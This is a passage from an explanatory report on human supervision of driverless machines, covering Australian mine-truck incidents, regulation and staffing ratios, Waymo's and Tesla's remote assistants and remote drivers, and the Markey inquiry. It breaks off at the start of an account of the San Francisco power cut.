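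Farms could end up paying some of these costs through insurance. The original British study assumed that an autonomous farm could buy liability cover for about the same price as a conventional one, but acknowledged that expensive insurance could stop farms from using the machines. Insurers would need accident data to set a reliable premium, but California's advisory committee found almost none.

Even a very low accident rate could justify full-time supervision. Suppose an autonomous tractor causes one severe accident in every 100,000 working hours, at a total cost of £2 million, which averages £20 per machine hour. A supervisor who prevented half of these accidents would save £10 an hour, slightly more than the wage in the British model, so it would make sense to keep one in the field full time even for a single tractor. If the rate were one in a million hours, the same supervisor would save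 only £1 an hour in accident costs.

Nobody has the data to say which rate is closer to the truth. Monarch's 1,300 hours in California were far too few to tell them apart. It is also unclear how many accidents a supervisor would prevent, given that people in the Manitoba experiments took about two and a half seconds just to acknowledge an alert. If supervisors prevent very few, the money would be better spent on improving sensors and brakes.

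Assuming a fixed intervention time also leaves out simultaneous failures. A software fault or a lost satellite signal could stop every machine on the farm at once, perhaps during the few dry days available for planting. The British model accounts for bad weather but not for this kind of failure. A farm with three drivers is unlikely to lose all of them on the same morning, whereas three tractors running the same software could easily fail together.

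Better accident data would not fully solve the problem, because a linear programme for a farm maximises the farm's own return. If a tractor injures a worker or somebody crossing the field, that person bears much of the loss. The most profitable level of supervision for the farm can therefore be lower than people near the machine would want, even if the farmer has estimated every cost to the farm correctly.

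## Mine trucks run from a control room in Western Australia

The farm models were based on assumptions about how much help a driverless machine needs, and they left out accidents, but mines have real experience of both. Australian mines have run driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, and the iron-ore mines of the Pilbara, a remote region in the north of Western Australia, have the longest record. The trucks carry rock from an excavator to a crusher or dump, day and night. State law requires mines to report serious incidents, so there are public records of them.

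More than 90 per cent of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara now drive themselves, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Controllers monitor them from a centre near Perth Airport, over 1,500 km away. BHP's South Flank mine has 41 driverless trucks, and the Roy Hill mine finished converting its 78 in late 2025. Evans puts the world total at more than 3,800 in 2025, with more in China than in Australia. An earlier count was 1,070 in 2022, including 706 in Australia. The two totals come from different firms, which may not have counted the same kinds of truck, so they give only a rough measure of growth.

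### How a truck gets its route

Each truck carries a detailed map of the mine, satellite positioning, a wireless link, and radar and lasers for detecting obstacles, according to *Autonomous haulage system*, a page from Komatsu, one of the main suppliers. A central traffic system assigns the truck a route. Screens in nearby manned vehicles show the stretch the truck may currently drive, called its permission line.

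Controllers run the fleet from a room at the mine or in a city. Each works with a "builder", who keeps the virtual mine up to date as excavators dig and roads move. Many other people work in the pit. They drive graders, bulldozers and the water carts that damp down dust, and they go out to trucks that have stopped. They also close areas to the trucks. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, someone in a light vehicle closed an area by pressing a button, but trucks drove into areas that people had forgotten to close.

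### From an obstacle to a restart

When a truck detects an object on the road ahead that it cannot identify, it brakes, sometimes hard enough to slide out of its lane. At Jimblebar, the software could not distinguish between a tumbleweed, a road divider and a vehicle without tracking equipment.

Somebody then has to clear the object. In *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine, who named this among the tasks that automation had left to people. The controller cannot see the road directly and depends on reports from the pit. The state's safety code for these mines lists remote restarts without adequate awareness of the truck's surroundings as a risk. It is therefore safest for a field worker to check the road, remove any object, move away and tell the controller, who then releases the truck.

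If the truck can't continue by itself, someone has to board it and drive. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), an independent study for the American mine-safety research agency NIOSH, describes two incidents in which this went wrong.

In December 2019, two trucks lost communication and two operators went to move them. The trucks were in "exception mode", a temporary stop, rather than "suspended" mode, in which they are safe to approach. The system projects a safety bubble around each tracked vehicle to keep trucks away from it. When the light vehicles in the area were deactivated, their bubbles disappeared and the trucks resumed work. One moved as an operator climbed into the cab, and the operator braked and switched it to manual. The other sounded its horn and drove forward as the second operator was about to board, and the operator stepped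 out of the way.

Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators did not notice the lights. The trucks also did not detect a person about to board. Every component had worked as designed, but the regulator found that staff could override functions meant to be critical safety controls. The rule used for stopped tractors, that anyone going to the machine disables it first, would have prevented both movements.

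The other incident happened in October 2018, after a truck had stopped on a ramp. Staff created a single lane so other trucks could pass. A worker then started the stopped truck manually and drove it into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position properly, so the other truck did not allow for it, and nothing in the cab warned the driver.

### What the state's code asks for

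The code is the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It is a guide to meeting legal duties, and courts may use it as evidence of what a mine should have known. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues point out that the code does not require on-site human supervision. It also excludes remote operations centres, so it sets no limit on how many trucks a controller may run.

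The code concentrates on the mine itself. Designers should keep driverless machines apart from people and manned vehicles where they can, control the entrances, and consider separate roads for light vehicles. Everyone on site should be trained in the hazards, and anyone assigned a task must show they are competent before starting it. The trucks should shut down safely when part of the system fails, and the mine should be as safe as a conventional one even if communications drop out.

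The code also recommends emergency procedures for isolating all or part of the driverless area and shutting down the machines. It does not specify a stop button for each person to carry, and in two of the regulator's records people in the pit raised the alarm by calling. In January 2018, a worker saw lightning strike a truck and one of its tyres explode. After an emergency call, every driverless truck on the site stopped and people withdrew to 400 metres. That May, workers saw a driverless drill rig cross a line of cones into a manned area because somebody had entered its boundary incorrectly. They called the controller, who stopped it about 15 metres from another drill. The call worked because drill rigs are slow, whereas a truck at 40 km/h would cover 15 metres in less than a second and a half.

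Manned vehicles in the driverless area carry tracking equipment and a screen, and a vehicle without them needs an escort that has them. This arrangement depends on people using it correctly. One driver misread the screen and stopped three metres from a truck. Another was looking at the screen, mounted between the front seats, when the vehicle's safety boundary crossed a truck's lane. In January 2018, a light vehicle failed to give way, passed within 10 metres of a braking truck and kept driving. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect its driver trusted the truck to stop.

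The international standard on the subject is ISO 17757. It was still being written when the code appeared, and the code's working group met the standard's drafting committee in 2014 to keep the two consistent. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) lists the 2019 edition, whose title covers the safety of autonomous and semi-autonomous machine systems. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider existing standards and guidelines incomplete because these documents don't adequately cover how people and the technology work together. The incidents with screens and mode lights support that criticism.

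### Three collisions

The regulator's public records from January 2010 to May 2021 include 53 incidents with driverless trucks. The most common kind, with 18 cases, was a manned vehicle getting in a truck's way. Seven of these ended in a collision.

WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains a collision on a night shift at Jimblebar in August 2014. A controller directed an autonomous truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The intersection was in the control system but was not marked on the ground, and the driver of an oncoming water cart did not realise that the truck would turn across the road. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart, too late to avoid it. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

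The controller was looking at a valid road, while the water cart driver was looking at an unmarked one. The driver was not fully aware of the truck's path, although a screen in the cart could have shown it. WorkSafe WA blamed inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads. The code, published the following year, lists failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one as a risk that mines should consider.

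On 11 February 2019, at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, a truck reversed into a parked one. According to press reports quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the truck had stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection. When the connection returned, the truck detected the parked one with its laser sensor and stayed still, but then reversed anyway. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed and, according to *Not so autonomous*, pointed out that the company's driverless trucks had safely covered 24.7 million km since 2012. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reply that there was clearly some kind of communication error between the truck and the control room. The regulator's one-sentence summary does not record what the controller could see or what Fortescue changed. People at other mines told the researchers that trucks detect obstacles poorly in reverse.

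The third collision came five weeks later at Jimblebar, at about 11 p.m. on 16 March. An empty truck lost traction in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. They were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h, and *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that nobody was believed to be working nearby. BHP told the regulator that the sudden change in weather was why it had not slowed the fleet, according to ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines attract Department of Mines, Industry Regulation*.

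This collision shows a weakness of remote control. A driver who sees rain can slow down and warn the others by radio, but driverless trucks cannot detect that a road is wet. They rely on traction control and on someone setting a lower speed limit in the system, and the controller may not know that one is needed until somebody in the pit reports the rain. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated, and stressed that someone must verify local conditions. Water carts can also make roads slippery, and in 2017 a truck slid on a ramp that one had soaked. Rain remained a hazard, and in February 2020 a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a wet ramp at a Western Australian pit.

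Nobody died in these collisions. The records end in May 2021, however, before many of today's trucks started work.

A formal investigation in New South Wales gives a better idea of what a remote supervisor can miss. In May 2019, at the Wilpinjong coal mine, a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a workstation. The main screen showed four camera views of whichever bulldozer the trainee had selected, and a small side panel showed two views of each of the others. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one bulldozer, another reversed into a manned excavator. The trainee had no reason to look at the side panel, where the second bulldozer's camera views were displayed. That bulldozer kept pushing to reach its programmed position, hit the excavator several times, and stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, when its control system registered a fault. The excavator's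 operator was unhurt. No collision-avoidance system was running, so the only protection was a rule that kept manned machines out of the bulldozer's lane.

### Are the driverless trucks safer?

These incidents should be compared with those involving human drivers. At Jimblebar, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell from 590 to 51 per million hours over the four years in which driverless trucks arrived. Rio Tinto recorded about 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its manned ones.

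A tenfold difference is probably too large to be an artefact, but both comparisons use the companies' own data, and automation was not the only difference. Most of Rio Tinto's driverless sites are in Australia, and its manned sites elsewhere may differ in other ways. Jimblebar may also have improved its roads and procedures during the same four years.

Automation also changed the kinds of accidents that happen. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found that the most common hazard with manned trucks involved the driver's awareness, while with driverless trucks it was the condition of the road. Loss of traction on wet roads accounted for 27 per cent of the driverless trucks' incidents at Jimblebar. A collision between two driverless trucks costs the company money but hurts nobody. People are in danger when a driverless truck slides towards a light vehicle whose driver expects it to stop.

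### Drivers removed and posts created

One controller told a researcher that a controller looks after 25 trucks on average, with one builder. This is one person's account, not an industry standard. It implies:

2 people ÷ 25 trucks = 0.08 human hours per machine hour.

A truck with a driver needs at least one person. But the figure of 0.08 people per truck leaves out those working in the pit. If four people there spent the whole shift recovering trucks, clearing objects and locking areas, the total would be 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 people per truck. That would still be a large saving in labour, and larger than most farms could expect, because so many trucks share so few people.

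The number of jobs also depends on shifts. If the 25 trucks ran around the clock with four crews, they would need 100 drivers, or eight controllers and builders if they were autonomous. A conventional mine also has controllers, so not all eight jobs are new. To keep total employment level, the autonomous mine would have to create more than 90 jobs in maintenance, software, networks and field support.

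Neither Evans nor Haight and Burgess-Limerick report how many jobs automation removed and how many it created. Companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies and that they needed more specialists in electronics, sensors and software. Work for drivers can still shrink without redundancies, because a company can move people to other mines or leave vacancies unfilled. At one Chilean mine, more than 200 employees interviewed for roles in the driverless system and 80 transferred. At the Boddington gold mine in Western Australia, many former drivers now supervise machines from a control room, but some chose to leave rather than retrain. An Australian skills body projects that the number of truck drivers will fall by more than 10 per cent by 2028, but this forecast does not measure how many jobs driverless trucks have already replaced.

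Control-room jobs spare people the dust and vibration of the cab and can be in a city, but the hours can be worse. *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (Chirgwin, 2021) draws on observations of seven Australian control rooms over six years and on Chirgwin's own work as a controller. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote Chirgwin's finding that controllers on 12-hour shifts often arrived before the production crews and left after them. Some worked six hours or even a whole shift without a break because nobody could replace them. Controllers who had expected automation to make their work easier found that it increased their workload, especially when a network fault, a sliding truck and a breakdown happened at the same time. A trainer said that burnout was common.

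Understaffing makes 25 trucks per controller look more efficient than it is. If a mine added a third person to relieve the controller and builder, the control room's share would rise from 0.08 to 0.12 human hours per machine hour. That is still little labour per truck, so the main obstacle to adding someone is probably a shortage of trained controllers. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe the shortage as a vicious circle in which having too few controllers leads to long hours, which cause more of them to leave.

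### What a farm or a public road lacks

Australian farm groups have already drawn on mining practice. Grain Producers Australia wrote its *Code of Practice* (2021) with machinery makers. The Western Australian regulator supported the code, which acknowledges the mining code. But many of the conditions that protect people at a mine are weaker or missing elsewhere.

| At the mine | On a farm | On a public road |
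|---|---|---|
| The company controls who enters | Visitors, walkers or animals may turn up | Anyone may enter |
| Everyone on site has training in the hazards | Workers can have it; visitors usually don't | Most road users have none |
| Manned vehicles broadcast their positions | Possible, since the farmer probably owns them all | Most vehicles do not |
| The company can slow or stop all traffic | Yes, in its own fields | It can stop only its own vehicles |
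| Field staff are on site day and night | Perhaps one or two people, often busy | A recovery crew has to travel |

The main thing a farm lacks, compared with a mine, is control over who enters. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues conclude that farm machines must be able to cope with unexpected people and animals. A tractor moves slowly, so it needs less distance to stop than a haul truck. A small farm also has too few machines to spread the cost of a control room over.

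A road vehicle has almost none of these protections. At Jimblebar, the water cart had a tracking device, a screen and a driver who worked at the mine, and the truck still hit it. A car on a public road has to predict what other drivers will do without any of that equipment. Its operator can keep its cars off the road in heavy rain but cannot slow the traffic around those already out.

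## Robotaxis in ordinary service: Waymo's advisers and Tesla's remote drivers

Unlike a mine, which can clear a road before it restarts a truck, a robotaxi company uses public roads, so its software has to handle ordinary traffic alone. Remote staff help in ambiguous situations. At Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, they answer questions and suggest paths while the software keeps driving. The carmaker Tesla does this too, but also lets remote staff steer, accelerate and brake when nothing else has worked.

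### One request for help

Suppose a Waymo car approaches roadworks where oddly placed cones could be closing either of two lanes. The software sends a remote agent a question about which lane is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives this example and describes the process with videos of real requests.

In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo explained that its software sends a request whenever more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question.

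The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D model of what the car's sensors have detected. Rewinding lets the agent see how the car got into difficulty, since they may have been helping a different car a minute earlier.

For the cones, the agent only has to answer the question. In harder cases, they can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to follow. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, for example, but on one blocked, narrow street an agent guided a car across one to make room for a truck. Other requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the cabin is clean.

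The software then compares the suggestion with what the car's sensors detect, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, the car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to create space, the agent suggests merging back into the road, and the car does so.

The software also keeps working on the problem while it waits. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. When an agent does answer, the exchange takes seconds on average, and the agent is then free to take the next request. If the car has stopped and cannot continue even with advice, Waymo may send a roadside crew to drive it away.

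This process starts only if the software detects its own uncertainty. Waymo's agents do not watch cars for errors, so if the software misreads a junction without detecting any uncertainty, the car sends no request and no agent sees the mistake. A passenger might notice and press the help button, but Waymo's cars drove nearly 48 per cent of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026 without a rider aboard (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

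### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars in six American cities. About half of its agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay between a car and an agent as about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Dividing the fleet by the number of agents gives:

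3,000 cars ÷ 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent.

This is not quite a supervision ratio, because no agent is responsible for a particular set of 43 cars. It also overstates how many cars each agent supports, since some of the fleet is always charging, being cleaned, under repair or parked. Waymo's mileage gives a better idea of how many are on the road. The fleet was driving just over four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour on average. If a car in service averages 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 were on the road at once, or 23 per agent. At 20 mph, the figure is 1,200 cars, or 17 per agent. The number also varies through the day, and Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day.

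With 1,600 cars on the road, the agents' time comes to about 0.04 human hours per machine hour, roughly half the control-room figure for the Australian mine trucks. Like the mine figure, this excludes everyone who attends the vehicles in person. Waymo describes the agents as a small part of its fleet support staff, who also include mechanics, depot workers and cleaners.

Waymo reported 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard and based on data from the state's regulator. That is 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, or about four for every 100 rides. At 15 mph, a car would make one such stop about every 14 hours. If each took two minutes of an agent's time (an assumption, since Waymo says only "a matter of seconds"), agents would be intervening for about 0.25 per cent of driving time, compared with the 10 per cent that the farm models assumed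 for tractors.

At that rate, the whole February fleet would have had about 120 assisted stops an hour, enough to keep four agents busy. The rest of the 70 agents would have been handling requests from cars that had not stopped, checking cabins, dealing with crashes or waiting. A company needs spare capacity because requests can arrive together, as they did when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025.

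The California count is only a rough measure of how much help the cars need. The state's Public Utilities Commission, or CPUC, defines a stoppage event as a car standing still when it should be moving. The count therefore misses help given to cars in motion. It also includes some help that the cars didn't need in order to proceed. Waymo told the CPUC that only an expert review of each stop could identify those cases.

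Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile over time. The California rate did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters is too short a period to disprove Waymo's claim, and the company was expanding its service, which may have exposed the cars to more unfamiliar streets.

The fleet has grown since February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg estimate of at least 3,800 cars by September. With 70 agents on duty, that would be 54 cars per agent, but Waymo may have hired more agents.

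### The response team and the 2 mph tool

Waymo's most experienced agents form its Event Response Team, which works only in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing.

The team often depends on someone at the scene. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer needed to move a Waymo car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he got into the front seat after about 30 seconds. He then spent nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, switching off the automation and driving the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the episode took less than three minutes. The recovery was quick only because an officer who could drive the car was already there.

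The team has a tool that can move a car stuck on a fast road a short distance without anybody on board. If the car has stopped partly in the lane next to the shoulder, an agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at one of several fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Waymo does not count this as remote driving. Under the test Shi and colleagues proposed, that would depend on whether the software still plans the movement or simply carries out the agent's command. Either way, using the tool is much closer to driving than answering a question about cones.

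The cars have spent much of 2026 off the fast roads for which Waymo designed the tool. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months until the end of July. It paused freeway rides nationwide again in November, after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California regulators to intervene, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Before the November pause, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo gives roadworks as an example of where an agent can help. On a city street, a car can usually slow down or stop while it waits a few seconds for the agent's answer. But at 65 mph it travels 95 feet every second, so the software has to handle the roadworks itself.

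### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published its findings on 31 March as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines the companies' letters with answers they later gave his staff.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay | Can staff drive remotely? |
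|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent; 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres; 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
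| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Only Waymo's letter gave the number of agents on duty, so nobody can calculate even a rough staffing ratio for the others. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that companies do not measure interventions in a standard way, so its figures could be misleading. Waymo called its figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, because the software resolves most of them itself.

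Motional instead disclosed that the share of its remote interactions that helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent in 2022 to about 6 per cent by 2026. This suggests that its software improved at that task, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall, because the total number of remote interactions could have risen while that share fell.

Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote staff had played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and Zoox referred him to its public crash reports. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March, although by then two of its cars had crashed while remote operators were driving them.

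### The senator's case and the companies' answer

The senator's office objected most strongly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Waymo was the only one of the seven to use agents overseas, and it requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. The office argued that traffic rules differ between countries, and that anyone who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American test. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reports that Markey also warned in his original letter that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles.

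Waymo replied that its agents, wherever they are based, cannot drive the cars, and that the software can reject any suggestion it classifies as unsafe. Agents train on local road rules and must pass a certification test for each type of request. In 2025 the standards organisation TÜV SÜD audited the programme, spending several days at one of the centres, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice for remote assistance.

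The companies' main defence is that remote help is not a safety system. They say the car should drive safely or stop even if an agent answers slowly or not at all, and that the software should ignore bad advice. A school bus incident casts doubt on the claim about bad advice. According to the senator's office, NTSB investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

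This incident points to a limit on what the software can check. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But when the software sends a question because it can't interpret a scene, it may have no independent way to tell that the answer is wrong. For high-risk questions, asking two agents or keeping the car stopped unless the answer is clear might be a better safeguard than relying on the software to catch errors.

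The senator's office asked whether the agent lacked a US licence or was looking at an outdated picture, but did not establish either. The licence is the more plausible concern, since a driving test would cover the rules about passing school buses. A quarter-second delay in the picture could matter if the sign was just coming out, but it would not hide a sign that had been out for several seconds.

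Waymo also argued that the distance to the Philippines matters less than the network route, pointing out that its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. The office replied, correctly, that the overseas delay was still two-thirds longer. But the difference is a tenth of a second in an exchange that takes several seconds, most of which the agent spends looking at the scene and deciding what to answer.

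Waymo would rather be judged by its crashes than by its requests for help. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that researchers at Hunter College in New York found Waymo's rate of serious crashes to be 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. The two comparisons use different groups of human drivers. A low crash rate would not settle the senator's complaint, because human help could be part of the reason for it.

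Markey has a strong case for disclosing how often that happens. California already publishes figures on Waymo's assisted stops, and the company has kept growing there, so a similar national figure seems unlikely to cause serious competitive harm. A regulator could address May Mobility's stronger objection, that measures are inconsistent, by defining the measure, as California did.

After publishing his findings, Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate and said he was drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Concern about overseas staff is bipartisan. In February the Republican congressman Buddy Carter had asked the Transportation Department to look into Waymo's agents in the Philippines, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The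 California Legislature's *SB 1246*, a bill sponsored by the Service Employees International Union, proposed requirements for remote assistants and for local technicians who attend incidents.

### Why delay matters more to a remote driver

Citing a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, the senator's office noted that research had found a delay of only 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledged that no research had found an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

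A remote driver works in a continuous loop. The picture travels from the car to the driver, who reacts, and the command travels back. Waymo's figure of 150 milliseconds is for one direction, so if both directions take equally long, the loop takes 300 milliseconds, or 500 from the Philippines, plus the driver's reaction time. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 feet in 300 milliseconds and 22 feet in 500, and the driver has to correct for this delay on every bend and for every pedestrian.

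An agent who is asked which lane is closed does not have this problem, because the cones will be in the same place half a second later. If a cyclist appears in the meantime, the software can respond without waiting for the agent. This is why Waymo considers its own delays acceptable. It contrasts itself with American and Chinese companies that use remote driving.

Losing the connection altogether is also less serious for Waymo's cars, which are supposed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. The remotely driven car that Brettin and colleagues simulated had to brake where it was when its link failed, because nobody was in control.

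A remote driver also gets less information than someone in the car. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) explain that remote drivers cannot feel acceleration, the slope of the road or the resistance of the pedals, and often cannot hear what is happening around the car. They also find it hard to judge speed and depth on a screen. The Las Vegas remote drivers whom Hans and Adamy studied made the mistakes you would expect from these limits, such as reacting late and drifting out of their lane.

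Tener and Lanir designed a tablet interface that replaces most of this steering with commands such as "Bypass from Left". Their prototype had 175 screens and covered three situations: police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic, and a stationary obstacle. Fourteen people with substantial experience operating ground vehicles remotely evaluated it. The prototype used images from a simulator and did not control a moving car, so the study tested whether operators could use and accept such commands but did not measure any gain in safety.

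Even so, Tener and Lanir would keep a steering wheel and pedals at the operator's desk, so that an operator could drive the car through a merge at a busy junction, where a simple command may not be enough. This exception is awkward because delay and poor depth perception are most dangerous at a busy junction. Tesla also keeps remote driving as a backup, but limits it to low speeds.

### Tesla takes the monitors out

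Tesla moved from onboard to remote supervision in stages. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* notes that the company had moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, where the steering wheel and pedals are harder to reach.

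Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), but most of the cars still had one when Markey published his findings at the end of March, according to the news site techyes (2026). Service in Dallas and Houston started in April. Electrek (2026) cited counts of about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

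A monitor in each car requires an hour of human work for every hour the car operates, and as the Tempe crash showed, the monitor's attention may lapse. Removing the monitors could save nearly all of this labour, but Tesla has not disclosed how many remote operators replaced them. Tesla told Markey that the operators wait for requests from a car or its passenger, and that internal software assigns them to a car, so they can't connect to one whenever they like. It said they can talk to the passenger, unlock the doors, restart the car's systems, change its route, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards.

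If none of that works, an operator may drive, which Tesla calls a "last resort" in its letter. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla requires the car to be stationary. The system first checks the connection and the car's condition, and the car cannot go faster than 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

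### Five crashes under remote control

American companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Tesla kept its descriptions of these crashes confidential until May 2026. Those descriptions and later reports include five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The details below come from Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026), Walford, and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

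| Date | City | What the remote operator did | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Took over when the monitor could not get the car to proceed; turned left over a kerb into a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | Took over to help with navigation; hit a temporary barricade at a construction site | About 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Drove from a dead-end street onto a grassy slope; hit a tree stump | 2 mph |
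| August 2026 | Dallas | Moved forward from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV; touched the SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Drove along an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster; hit the dumpster | About 1 mph |

A monitor was on board in the first two crashes. In July 2025, this person had asked for help and was then in the car while somebody else drove it into a fence. Having people in both places did not prevent the crash, perhaps because a monitor in the passenger seat had too little time or control to stop it. (Engadget puts the monitors in both crashes behind the wheel, which would be harder to explain.)

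Delay could have contributed to these two crashes. At 8 or 9 mph, a car travels about four feet in 300 milliseconds, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. Delay is a poor explanation for the Dallas crash, because at 0.4 mph the car would have moved only about two inches in that time. The operator more likely misjudged the gap on the screen, or the cameras did not show the side of the car clearly enough. The collisions with the tree stump and the dumpster also look like problems of seeing and judging distance, although Tesla's reports do not give a cause.

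Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because companies do not file crash reports about takeovers that went well. Tesla has not published the total number of takeovers, so the crash rate is unknown. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be a terrible record, but five in 50,000 might be acceptable for such slow manoeuvres.

The same problem affects comparisons with other companies. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. But neither company's staff drive remotely, so the finding confirms the companies' descriptions of their operations and doesn't show how well Tesla's operators drive. By late November 2026, Tesla's robotaxi crashes totaled 43, and the number under remote control was still five.

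The reports also show how easily remote driving can be left out of the statistics. Tesla marked the operator as remote in only three of the five, starting with the Houston crash. The remote driving in the other two became known only when Tesla released the written descriptions. In all five, Tesla reported its automated driving system as engaged, even though it described a person as driving. To compare remote driving with remote assistance, a regulator would first need companies to record which one was happening.

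In four of the five cases, the car had already stopped or could not proceed by itself, according to Motorhead, so Tesla was choosing between using a remote driver and waiting for someone to arrive. If the car is blocking traffic or an ambulance, a small risk of scraping a dumpster at walking pace may be worth taking. An empty car stopped in a quiet alley can usually wait, and somebody standing beside it could see the dumpster.

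## When many vehicles ask for help at once: the San Francisco power cut

Hundreds of robotaxis stopping at junctions on the same evening can obstruct a city. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars began sending requests to remote agents to confirm that the cars could cross. The agents could not keep up, so some cars stood in the road waiting for a reply, and a few blocked emergency crews.

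### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check" before crossing. The software resolves most requests by itself, but Waymo (2026) told the state regulator, the CPUC, that cars making these checks wait for an agent to deal with them.

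The times below come from that filing, the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), PG&E's statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, and text messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
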